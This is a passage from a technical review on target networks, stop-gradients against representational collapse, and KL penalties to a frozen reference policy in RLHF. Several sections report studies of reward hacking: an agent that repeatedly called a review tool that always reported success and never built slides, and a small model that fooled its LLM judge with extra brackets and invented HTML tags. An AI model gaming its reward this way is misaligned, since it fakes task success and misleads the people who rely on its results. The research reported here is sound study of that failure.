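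In *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) built an algorithm that needed no target network, using an approximate condition for when an update shrinks the largest error. It matched or came close to the best methods of the time on standard simulated-robot tasks. So a frozen copy was already known to be only one of several ways to prevent divergence, and later work has measured how much it contributes.

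Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning*, removed the target network from DQN on 15 Atari games. This reduced the area under the learning curve, which reflects both learning speed and final score, by 60%. When the network used LayerNorm, which rescales the signals within a layer to a standard mean and spread, removing the target network reduced this area by only 10%. LayerNorm can therefore provide much of the benefit that DQN gets from the frozen copy.

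Part of the remaining benefit comes from limiting overestimation. The maximum in the Q-learning target favors actions whose values the network overestimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently wrong by +1 or −1, with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 0.5 instead of 0. When the current network computes the target, this excess feeds back into its estimates immediately, which freezing the target network delays.

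Hendawy, Metternich and colleagues (2025), in *Use the Online Network If You Can*, tested this explanation with a method called MINTO. For each possible next action, it takes the lower of the live and frozen estimates:

y = r + γ·max min[Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), Q(s′, a′; θ)]

MINTO's target uses the live network's more recent estimate when it is lower than the frozen one, and the frozen estimate otherwise. On 15 Atari games, MINTO improved the area under the learning curve by about 18% over DQN with the original network design, and by about 24% with a larger design and LayerNorm. Taking the higher estimate gave the worst results, even worse than using the live network alone. Averaging the two, or picking one at random, did about as well as ordinary DQN. This is strong evidence that overestimation is the main danger in fresh targets, at least in these games. MINTO still keeps the whole frozen copy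 in memory and adds a pass through the live network for each update.

### Shrinking or removing the copy

A full target network doubles the memory needed for value networks. That mattered little for the small networks of 2015, but it limits the size of the live network when both have to fit on one processor.

Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) dropped the target network in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*. They proved that LayerNorm combined with a penalty on large weights can make temporal-difference learning converge, even with off-policy data and a nonlinear network. Their algorithm, PQN, also discards the replay buffer and learns from many copies of the game running in parallel, which isn't possible with a single physical robot. PQN was competitive with Rainbow, a much more elaborate descendant of DQN, and ran up to 50 times faster than DQN. The speedup comes largely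 from the parallel games, and most of the memory saving comes from removing the buffer, so neither shows how much time or memory a target network takes.

Past results also count against removing the target network. Vincent and colleagues point to two methods designed to work without one, and both got better results when researchers later added one.

Vincent and colleagues freeze a copy of only the value network's last layer, a linear map, or head, that turns the features computed by earlier layers into values. The frozen head takes the live network's features as input. For plain DQN, this change cut the loss caused by removing the target network from 60% to 18%.

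The full method improves results further by adding more heads. A frozen head supplies targets for a second head, which supplies targets for a third, and so on. Every so often, each head copies the parameters of the next one in the chain. This lets the network learn several rounds of value estimates at once, which recovers some of the time lost to frozen targets. With LayerNorm and nine learned heads, the method beat DQN with a full target network by 6%, using about half as many parameters. With 49 learned heads, performance fell slightly, perhaps because the shared features could not support so many estimates.

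The method also reduced the number of parameters in other settings. On hard simulated-robot tasks, a frozen last layer made up for removing the target network, which cut total parameters by 49%. In a version of the word game Wordle played by a small language model, the method removed 88 million of 264 million parameters and learned slightly faster than the original. When the network learned only from a fixed set of recorded Atari games, the method narrowed the performance gap to the full target network from 26% to 6%.

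When only the head is frozen, the targets still move whenever the features change, whereas a full target network keeps them fixed between copies. Vincent and colleagues measured how far each update shifted the targets and found that they moved less with a frozen head than with no frozen part. The frozen head also produced gradients closer to those of a full target network, especially early in training.

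## Stop-gradients and slow target encoders in representation learning

An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, which other programs can use to sort or search pictures. In self-supervised learning, the encoder learns without human labels. A common method makes two views of one picture, for example by cropping it differently and changing its colours, and trains the network to predict one view's representation from the other's. The hope is that the encoder will keep what the views share, such as a dog, and drop what differs, such as the tint.

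The same network shapes both the prediction and the target, as in value learning. But value learning also has rewards from the environment, and Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that self-prediction has no such anchor. With an encoder f, a predictor q and two views v and v′, the loss is

loss = ‖q(f(v)) − f(v′)‖²

If an encoder returns the same vector for every picture and the predictor returns that vector too, the loss is zero, but the representation contains no information about the pictures. Researchers call this representational collapse. In partial collapse, the outputs still vary, but only in a few directions.

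### Two ways to hold the target still

Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, introduced a method known as BYOL, which computes the target with a moving-average copy of the encoder. One training step goes as follows:

1. The live encoder processes view v, and the predictor turns the result into a prediction p.
2. The target encoder, the slow copy, processes view v′ and outputs z′.
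3. The loss is 2 − 2·cos(p, sg[z′]), which is zero when the two vectors point the same way. The program then swaps the views and adds the second loss.
4. The gradient updates the live encoder and the predictor. None of it reaches the target encoder.
5. The target encoder's parameters ξ take a moving-average step toward the live parameters θ: ξ ← τθ + (1−τ)ξ.

To test BYOL, the researchers froze the trained encoder and trained a linear classifier on its outputs, using ImageNet's labels. With a standard network, the classifier reached 74.3% accuracy, then a record for self-supervised training.

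SimSiam, which Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, presented a few months later, has no slow copy. The same encoder processes both views, giving z₁ and z₂, and the predictor turns these into p₁ and p₂:

loss = −½·cos(p₁, sg[z₂]) − ½·cos(p₂, sg[z₁])

In the first term, the gradient flows back through the predictor and the encoder's processing of view 1, and stops at z₂. The second term swaps the two views.

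### What the original experiments found

Grill and colleagues varied how fast the target encoder followed the live one. In the three middle rows, τ started at the value shown and shrank during training.

| Fraction τ of the gap closed per step | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (random network, never updated) | 18.8% |
| 0.001 | 69.8% |
| 0.01 | 72.5% |
| 0.1 | 68.4% |
| 1 (no lag, stop-gradient only) | 0.3% |

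Guessing gives 0.1%, so a target with no lag was useless. A permanently frozen random network scores only 1.4% by itself, yet a network trained to predict its outputs scored 18.8%. In *Self-Adaptive Training*, Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2021) trained a network to predict fixed random noise assigned to each picture. On the small CIFAR-10 images, it reached 57%, compared with 38% for an untrained network. Predicting a frozen target can evidently help even if the target contains no knowledge, presumably because the learner has to tell the pictures apart to fit it. But a frozen target can't improve, which motivated BYOL's slow updates.

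BYOL also collapsed, to 0.2%, when the researchers kept the slow copy but removed the predictor. At first, then, both parts seemed necessary.

SimSiam reached 67.7% accuracy without a slow target encoder. When the stop-gradient was removed, the loss fell almost immediately to −1, its lowest possible value, the outputs became constant, and accuracy dropped to 0.1%. Removing the predictor had the same effect, because the two halves of the loss then compare the same pair of vectors and each half supplies the gradient that the other blocks, so the stop-gradient only halves the size of the step.

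The difference from BYOL's 0.3% seems to depend on how well the predictor keeps up with the encoder. A good enough predictor can replace the slow copy. When Grill and colleagues removed the copy, raising the predictor's learning rate gave 66.5% accuracy, and solving for the best linear predictor on each batch gave 52.5%.

The evidence that a slow target can replace the predictor is weaker. Chen and He dropped the predictor and used a moving average of each picture's own past representations as its target, which gave 55.0% accuracy. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient*, used a different method to avoid collapse without a predictor. Their method takes two views of each of two pictures, finds the closest two representations from different pictures, and freezes the other two as targets. Each update then tends to pull the close pair apart.

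Slow copies can still help in longer training runs. In Chen and He's own comparison, SimSiam, which has no slow copy, was more accurate than BYOL, which uses one, after 100 passes through the data (68.1% to 66.5%), but less accurate after 800 (71.3% to 74.3%).

### The collapsed solution is still a minimum

A stop-gradient changes how the program computes an update but not the value of the loss, so the constant encoder still has a loss of zero. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) proves that when a loss only matches views and predicts hidden patches, with no further term, the constant encoder is a global minimum even with a stop-gradient. If training avoids collapse, it does so because its updates lead the encoder to a different solution.

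A model with two weights shows how. It is the smallest case of the linear networks that Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, analyzed. The encoder multiplies its input by w and the predictor multiplies the result by p. The input has variance 1, and each view adds independent noise with variance 0.25. Half the average squared error is then

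loss = ½w²·[(p − 1)² + 0.25(p² + 1)]

The bracket is always positive, so only w = 0, which is collapse, gives zero loss. In the limit of small steps, w changes at these rates:

full gradient: −w·[(p − 1)² + 0.25(p² + 1)]

stop-gradient: p·w·(1 − 1.25p)

The full gradient always shrinks w, because shrinking the target reduces the error. With the stop-gradient, w grows whenever p is between 0 and 0.8, and p moves toward 0.8. Starting from w = 1 and p = 0, with both weights learning at the same speed, training ends at p = 0.8 and w ≈ 1.28, where the loss is 0.37. The updates stop there even though the point isn't a minimum of the loss and a loss of zero is possible.

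Grill and colleagues suspect that BYOL's updates don't perform gradient descent on any single loss over the parameters of both the online and target networks.

### Why the predictor should learn faster

Training can still collapse from a bad starting point. Suppose w starts at 0.5 and p at −1, so the predictor has the wrong sign. If p learns a times as fast as w, the quantity w² − p²/a stays constant during training. With a = 1, w shrinks to zero while p stops at about −0.87. With a = 5, p crosses zero before w reaches it, and w recovers to 0.42. A faster predictor therefore shrinks the set of starting points that end in collapse.

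However, a faster predictor also limits how much the encoder grows. From the good start at w = 1 and p = 0, w² ends at 1 + 0.64/a, so with a very fast predictor w barely increases. In the extreme case, the predictor is always optimal, so p is 0.8 from the start and w never changes.

Tang and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear models. If the predictor is always optimal and the target has a stop-gradient, the covariance matrix of the representation stays constant, so features that start out different can't merge. They can still rotate together toward directions that are easier to predict, which is how the encoder learns. In simulations on 100 random problems, the features began to merge when the researchers removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor. The theorem rules out collapse but doesn't guarantee a good representation, because the rotation can stop at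 a poor one.

In real networks, the encoder seems to have to grow as well. When Tian and colleagues solved for the optimal linear predictor at every batch, accuracy on the STL-10 image dataset was only 41%, compared with 74% to 75% for a linear predictor trained by gradient descent. A rule derived from their theory, which sets the predictor from the statistics of its inputs, worked better. It reached 72.4% on ImageNet, almost the same as BYOL's usual two-layer predictor.

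In their analysis, the slow copy helps early in training, when the encoder grows quickly. The copy lags behind, so the targets are small and easier for the predictor to match. The targets then grow as the copy catches up. However, this slows training, and small targets can leave more features stuck at zero. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, also has to stay moderate. In the two-weight model, collapse becomes unavoidable once the decay rate exceeds 0.2.

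None of this lets the slow copy reverse a collapse. Giakoumoglou and colleagues prove that if the live encoder converges, the copy converges to the same point, whether or not that point is collapsed.

### Collapse caused by conflicting examples

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, leave the network out and train the representations directly. Each sample is a point, each class label is a point, and the loss pulls samples toward their labels. If every sample belongs to one class, the classes stay apart, even though merging them would also give zero loss. Collapse begins when a fraction r of the samples belong to all the classes at once. A label v can then be at rest only if

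v = (1 − r)·v + r·v̄

where v̄ is the average of all the labels. For any r above zero, this means v = v̄, so every label ends up at the same point.

If a fraction r of the samples conflict, they pull the labels together at about r times the speed at which the network fits ordinary samples. With 5% of samples in conflict, collapse is about 20 times slower than fitting, so training can appear to work for a long time. When Yao and colleagues trained an ordinary network with learned labels on the MNIST handwritten digits, training accuracy rose quickly and then declined, while the loss kept falling.

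Yao and colleagues then added a shared linear layer as a predictor. Collapse was still the only possible resting point with full gradients, but a stop-gradient added resting points where the classes stayed apart in some directions and merged in others. With the stop-gradient, accuracy on MNIST stayed high, and the loss no longer reached the very low values that had accompanied collapse. They caution that the randomness of training could still cause an occasional collapse, especially in very long runs.

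### Losses that rule out collapse

The alternative is to change the loss so that a constant output is no longer a minimum. Contrastive methods do this by pushing the representations of different pictures apart, which requires many other pictures for comparison. Grill and colleagues found that SimCLR, a leading contrastive method, got rapidly worse with smaller batches, while BYOL was stable from 4,096 pictures down to 256. SimCLR also depended more on the choice of views. When cropping was the only alteration, it lost 27.6 percentage points of accuracy and BYOL lost 13.1.

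A newer approach adds a penalty based on the overall distribution of the outputs. *LeJEPA* (2025) introduced a penalty called SIGReg, which picks random directions and checks whether a batch of representations follows a standard bell curve along each one. A constant output fails this check badly. The method uses no slow copy or stop-gradient, and *LeJEPA* reports tests on more than 60 network designs, with up to 1.8 billion parameters. It is one of the joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), many of which predict the representation of a hidden part of the input from the visible part.

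Recent comparisons don't all favour the penalty. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system for automating engineering work, reports its best results on later tasks from a JEPA with a slow target encoder. But such runs often collapsed, while runs with SIGReg generally didn't, so the paper recommends SIGReg as the more robust choice. *What masking geometry works best for EEG foundation models?* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, used automatic alarms for collapse, and none went off in any reported run with a slow target encoder. Both results make sense if a slow target encoder only influences the path training takes, because that path also depends on the data, the network and the settings.

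Giakoumoglou and colleagues compared three versions of a small image model trained with SIGReg and a contrastive loss. Accuracy was 57.5% with a slow copy of the encoder, 55.0% with only a stop-gradient and 55.9% with neither. The run with neither nearly collapsed early on, but the SIGReg penalty reversed this. In this setting, the slow copy wasn't needed to prevent collapse, but it was worth using for its accuracy, even though it required keeping a second encoder in memory.

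A penalty also has to be strong enough. When the same researchers replaced the contrastive loss with plain matching, the effective rank of the outputs fell from 87.5 to 9.4 even with SIGReg, meaning that they varied substantially in only about nine directions. A heavier penalty increased the spread but reduced accuracy. Other penalties can destabilize training. In *Drive vs. Decay* (2026), a penalty on the variance and covariance of the outputs did so in both runs that used it. In the same study, SIGReg raised the effective rank of a JEPA with a slow copy from 107 to 186, but a redesigned predictor did better, and combining the two worked best.

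Changing the loss so that its best solution isn't collapsed doesn't guarantee that training will find that solution either. *Re-JEPA* (2026) gives an example in which a collapsed solution has a higher loss than a good one, but the gradient there is still zero. The encoder and the predictor each have a single weight, and the loss depends only on the product of the two. If both weights are zero, a small change to either one leaves the product at zero, so neither receives an update. Ordinary training would rarely start exactly there.

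A representation can be well spread without being useful. Giakoumoglou and colleagues got the highest effective rank, 248.4, from a variance and covariance penalty, but its accuracy was about four points lower than SIGReg's. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) argues that the gap between spread and usefulness will be wider for text, where many different words can fill the same blank. It predicts that a text model trained with SIGReg would pass every test for collapse and still do much worse on later tasks than BERT, an older model that predicts the missing words themselves.

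## KL penalties to a frozen reference policy

The KL penalty discourages the live policy from moving far from a frozen reference policy, whereas a slow target encoder produces outputs that the live network learns to match. The larger the penalty, the less the live policy follows the reward, including where the reward is wrong.

### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, training maximizes

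E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

where y is an answer sampled from the policy π, r(y) is its reward, π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the size of the penalty. The KL divergence is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y)·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each answer keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z rescales the results so that they sum to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a short proof. For any policy π,

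E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The term β·log Z is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B. The formula multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(1/β):

| β | Factor on B's odds | Probability of B | KL from the reference |
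|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no movement) | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

Now suppose the reward is wrong and B is a bad answer. At β = 0.5, the policy still gives the good answer 55% of the time, but at β = 0.1 it almost never does. The penalty limits the damage only in the first case, and even there B is 4.5 times as common as it was. The formula is the same whether the reward is right or wrong, so if B is actually the better answer, β = 0.5 leaves the policy giving the worse one 55% of the time.

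The penalty protects more strongly against answers that the reference rarely produces. If B had started at one in a million, β = 0.5 would leave it at about seven in a million, and β = 0.1 would raise it to only 2%. But β = 0.05 would raise it to 99.8%, so the protection holds only while reward differences are moderate compared with β. An answer to which the reference gives exactly zero probability can never appear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give every token some probability, although the probability of a whole answer can be extremely small.

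### What the fixed reference protects

A reward model learns from judgments of particular answers, often written by the model that becomes the reference. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that the penalty keeps the policy near those answers, where the reward model has training data and the language is known to be reasonable. Because the reference learned from human-written text, it also brings some outside evidence into the loop: a great deal about how fluent answers look, though nothing about which of two fluent answers is better. A similar penalty helped keep the output of Anthropic's verbalizer in readable English.

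The penalty also preserves variety. Without it, the best policy gives the highest-scoring answer every time, even when another answer scores almost as well. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call this preference collapse and note that it disregards the preferences of minorities. If two answers start out equally likely and score 1.0 and 0.9, the best policy gives the higher-scoring one 55% of the time with a penalty of β = 0.5, and 100% of the time without a penalty.

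The penalty also limits what the policy can learn. In *CARE-RFT* (2026), it preserved factual accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), but models trained without it improved more on mathematics problems. The penalty on a token grows without bound as the token's probability under the reference policy approaches zero, so it can outweigh any reward for a reasoning step that the reference policy would almost never take. Lambert adds that a higher penalty may mean more training steps.

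### The penalty to the previous policy

Many training programs also limit how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself. Engineers usually sample a batch of answers and use it for several updates. The answers become less representative as the policy changes, so large updates are unreliable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for this stage, therefore removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% from its value under the policy that generated the batch. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* that a KL penalty to the current policy can also limit the size of policy updates.

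The KL penalty to the current policy differs from the penalty to the frozen reference, though they are easy to confuse because both involve an earlier policy. The penalty to the current policy stabilizes individual updates but doesn't limit their combined effect, because the point of comparison moves with the policy. For example, fifty increases of 20% multiply a probability by about 9,000.

In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to research and build slide presentations with 14 tools. They kept the 20% limit on each step but set β to 0, removing the KL penalty. After 200 steps, the model scored 0.724 for quality, up from 0.544 before training, and finished 96% of its presentations. By step 300, its quality score had fallen to zero. At step 1,000, it called the tool for reviewing a presentation on all 35 of its turns and never made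 a slide. That tool always reported success, which earned 0.01 each time, while more useful tools could fail and lose points. Meanwhile, the average training reward rose from about −0.95 to about −0.1.

The researchers blame the collapse on the missing KL penalty, the bonus for harmless actions, and the comparison of only two attempts per prompt. They did not repeat the run with a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty would have prevented the collapse. Limiting each update was enough for 200 steps but not for 1,000.

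When training limits the policy's distance from both the frozen reference and the current policy, fewer policies satisfy both limits as the current policy moves away from the reference. He et al. argue that this rules out good policies that training could have reached by safe steps.

### Resetting the reference

Some methods replace the reference during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can dominate the loss in long runs, so that the policy barely changes. It therefore refreshes the reference periodically, as DeepSeek did, and clears the optimizer's stored state each time. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) resets the reference late in training, when the model has to reason almost entirely in a new language and the earlier reference no longer suits the task. Removing both the reset and the penalty lowered performance substantially,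 but that comparison doesn't separate their effects.

A reset changes more than the timing of the penalty. Suppose every round reaches its optimum before the next reset. Then

π₁ ∝ π_ref·exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁·exp(r/β) = π_ref·exp(2r/β)

and after k rounds

π_k ∝ π_ref·exp(k·r/β)

This is the optimum of a single run with the original reference and a penalty of β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.5 therefore end exactly where one run at β = 0.1 does:

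| Round | Probability of B | KL from that round's reference | KL from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.451 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.858 | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.978 | 0.09 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.01 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 0.9996 | 0.002 | 2.30 |

If B's reward is an error, resets gradually undo the protection that β = 0.5 gave. An engineer who watches only the KL from the latest reference would see it fall toward zero and might mistake this for stability, even though the policy now almost never gives the original answer.

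*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this kind of training, describes a failure it calls reference drift, in which the reward and the KL from the reference keep climbing while scores on held-out tests fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. It warns that refreshing the reference weakens the anchor to the base model's abilities. To preserve those abilities, it recommends keeping the original reference and either raising β or stopping earlier.

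He and colleagues propose a compromise. They penalize movement from the starting policy π₀ and the current policy π_t together, with weights α and 1−α. This is equivalent to a penalty to one blended reference:

blended reference ∝ π₀^α · π_t^(1−α)

On a dataset of requests for help, a language model judge preferred this method's answers to the starting model's 88.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for ordinary PPO. The blended reference moves but remains anchored. If each round reaches its optimum, the method's formula implies that the policies settle at the optimum for a fixed reference with a penalty of α·β. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.5, the two-answer policy would approach the fixed-reference result for β = 0.1 and stay there. Under full resets, it would pass that point in the sixth round and keep going.

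Zhang and Ba use a moving average of the policy as the reference, so the reference is never fixed. When the policy is close to the reference, the penalty's gradient is roughly proportional to the difference in their parameters, weighted by how strongly each parameter affects the output. A moving average eventually trails a steadily changing policy by a constant gap, so the pull toward the reference stops growing. The penalty therefore resists fast movement but doesn't limit the total distance the policy can move.

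### Why resets can beat an equivalent penalty

If resets only lowered β, an engineer could simply choose a lower β. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this in February 2026 by training small language models to summarize Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for human judges. It labelled the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model, the policies trained against the smaller one, and the large model then compared their summaries with human ones. The researchers also tried general instructions, with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. These are the shares of comparisons that each policy won:

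| Task and model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Resets gave large gains for three of the four summarizers, and for Pythia 1B, no fixed β that the researchers tried matched the results with resets. They compared β = 0.3 with resets every 200 steps against a fixed β of 0.06. By step 1,200, when the theory predicts similar results, both policies got similar scores from the smaller reward model they were trained against, but the larger reward model scored the policy with resets much higher.

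For a fairer comparison, Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reference but lowered the penalty to β/i in round i, so that each round had the same theoretical optimum as the corresponding round with resets. This schedule worked better than a fixed β but worse than resets. They suggest that a penalty to the reset reference keeps the policy near a good region found in the previous round, while a weaker penalty to the original reference doesn't.

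If every earlier round had reached its exact optimum, the objective in round i with resets would be i times the scheduled one, plus a constant. The two objectives would then have the same optimum, and Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, largely cancels differences in scale. The advantage of resets therefore has to come from real training falling short of the optimum. A reset anchors the next round to the policy that training reached, which may have useful properties that the formula leaves out.

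According to Ackermann and colleagues, flatness is one such property. A policy is in a flat region if small changes to its parameters hardly affect its reward. A sharp peak often means that the reward model gives very different scores to nearly identical answers, which is more likely to be an error than a real difference in quality. In one of their runs, the gradient was large at the start of each round and the reward rose quickly. After the reward levelled off, the gradient and the sharpness fell and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers, so the next round began with a better training signal. Rounds of 200 or more steps worked better than short ones, as this account predicts. However, their proof assumes a continuous range of actions, while a language model chooses among discrete tokens.

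On general instructions, resets did slightly worse than a fixed reference for the two larger models, which is a reason for caution. The researchers got the best results on this task by penalizing large gradients directly, with no KL penalty. The 3B model trained this way won 59.2% of its comparisons. If resets work because of flatness, they may be a slow and indirect way to get it.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a different argument for resets, which applies even when the reward is perfect. The formula for π* gives the best policy but doesn't guarantee that gradient updates will reach it quickly. Suppose three answers have rewards of 0, 0.95 and 1, and the policy gives them with probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%. A small update favours the middle answer most because the policy samples it most often, so the probability of the best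 answer falls even though the expected reward rises.

Huang and colleagues prove that, in one example, training makes the best answer exponentially rare before its probability recovers, even with exact gradients and a starting model that gives that answer at least one time in six. A fixed reference doesn't prevent this, because β must be very small for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, and a penalty that weak has little effect until the best answer has nearly vanished. Resetting the reference between rounds allows a strong penalty in each round, which keeps the best answer from becoming rare while the rounds add up to a large improvement. In the same example, the number of steps then grows only as a power of the required accuracy.

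The full guarantees cover a simplified policy that learns weights on top of frozen features. They also assume that the reward is the true goal. If the reward is wrong, training can satisfy the same theorem and efficiently reach a bad policy.

### Limiting movement or repairing the reward

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) object in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reference penalty limits how far the policy follows a faulty reward but does not correct the reward. The penalty also suppresses useful improvements and does not settle what the policy should optimize. In the two-answer example, no value of β can show that B is bad.

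Their alternative assumes that the true rewards for a prompt may differ from the learned ones by a total of up to δ. Training then minimizes the worst possible regret, which is how much the policy would lose compared with the best policy for the true rewards. The worst case puts the whole error on one answer, the one for which

learned reward − δ·(current probability)

is highest. This is typically an answer that scores well but that the policy rarely gives. Training adds a small bonus for it, which discourages the policy from concentrating on a single favourite. On their benchmark, the method reached a peak true reward of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for the same kind of training without the correction and 1.20 for PPO.

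This doesn't make the frozen reference useless. The method still measures drift from it to decide how large δ should be. And when δ is very large, the theoretical optimum gives every possible answer the same probability, which would mostly produce nonsense. A very large β returns the policy to the reference, which at least writes sensible text. (The practical algorithm considers only answers that the policy has sampled, so it avoids the worst of this.)

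Limiting how far the policy can move is also reasonable when the reward can be trusted only near the answers it was trained on. The engineers may have no better reward, and this one may still support real improvement within that region. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this succeeds. If reward errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are sufficiently rare, loosening the KL penalty can make the best policies arbitrarily good. If large errors are more common, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

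If this defence is right, the penalty should matter less as the reward improves, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found something similar. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, a KL penalty and several other stabilizing techniques extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. Training with a 72-billion-parameter reward model was stable without these techniques, and the results were equal or slightly better when they were left out. The report tested the techniques together, so the penalty's own effect is unknown.

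### Training without the penalty

Many recent reasoning models learn from checkable rewards, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct. A program that checks answers against a known solution is just as accurate when the reasoning is unfamiliar, so the policy doesn't have to stay near the reference for the reward to remain valid. The policy may even need to move far from it, because useful chains of reasoning can look quite unlike what the starting model writes. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, both from 2025, among the large models trained without the KL penalty, while Kimi K2 kept it.

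They also compared the two kinds of reward on the same school mathematics problems. A rule checked the answer in some runs, while in others a small language model judged it after being given the correct solution.

| Source of reward and model | Accuracy without a penalty | Accuracy with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rule, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% |
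| Judge, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the penalty brought no benefit and lowered the smaller model's score by about eight percentage points. With the judge, the larger model, which had started at 37.5%, ended up working with the penalty and useless without it. The smaller model, when trained without the penalty, learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The researchers did not tune β for these runs, so a weaker penalty might have reduced the score less.

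A checkable reward can still have loopholes. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to a trillion parameters on mathematics, starting from a base model with no human examples of reasoning. Under a loose formatting rule, the model added endless garbled text after its answers. The researchers closed the loophole by changing the reward to require that responses stop properly. Adjusting the KL coefficient β could not have made that change to the reward.

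Checkable rewards also don't guarantee stable training. In a test on a 104-billion-parameter model, removing the KL penalty from the first stage made the reward crash. One program generated answers and another computed updates, and small numerical differences made them assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Without the penalty, this gap grew out of control and the model's outputs lost their variety. The fixed reference had been keeping training stable, a role usually expected of the penalty to the previous policy.

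For the trillion-parameter model, Tang and colleagues kept the penalty in the first stage. They then fine-tuned the original base model on shortened versions of the trained model's correct solutions, which reduced the numerical gap. For the second stage, they removed the penalty because they expected it to restrict exploration. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 87.3% to 91.6% during this stage. They made other changes at the same time, so the result shows that training can succeed without the penalty from a good starting point, but not that removing the penalty caused the gain.

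The case for a penalty is stronger when the model supplies its own reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for being certain of their answers, so training raised their confidence, which in turn raised their reward. A penalty of 0.005 slowed the resulting collapse but only moderately reduced it.

Leaving out the penalty also saves memory and computation. The reference is a full copy of the model, and a model with 7.6 billion parameters takes about 15 gigabytes of memory at ordinary precision. As *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, the reference needs no gradients but has to process every sampled answer in full. The extra time can be small. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' setups, generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step and updating the policy took 0.06 seconds, and running the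 reference should take less time than an update. Memory is often the bigger problem, although engineers who train only a small set of added weights can switch them off to get the reference back without storing a second copy.

### What a small average KL can hide

Engineers often monitor the KL from the reference to measure how much the policy has changed. Because this KL is an average, it can stay small even when something important changes.

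Suppose the reference policy gives a particular answer once in a million attempts, and that answer mistakenly gets a reward of 1,000. Raising its probability to 1% adds about 10 to the average reward but produces a KL of only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the modest shift at β = 0.5 in the two-answer example. Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed case allows this kind of error, which a user would see once in every hundred answers.

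A policy can also lose much of its variety while incurring only a small KL penalty. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the usual KL penalizes answers that the reference would rarely give, but not the loss of answers that it often gave. If the reference solves a problem in 100 equally likely ways and the policy uses only 50 of them, equally often, the KL is 0.69. With the two distributions swapped, the KL is infinite, because the policy gives no probability to solutions that the reference still uses. *ARMOR* therefore tracks both KLs, and found that the swapped KL was much higher in runs where the policy had narrowed to a few shortcuts and its performance had fallen.

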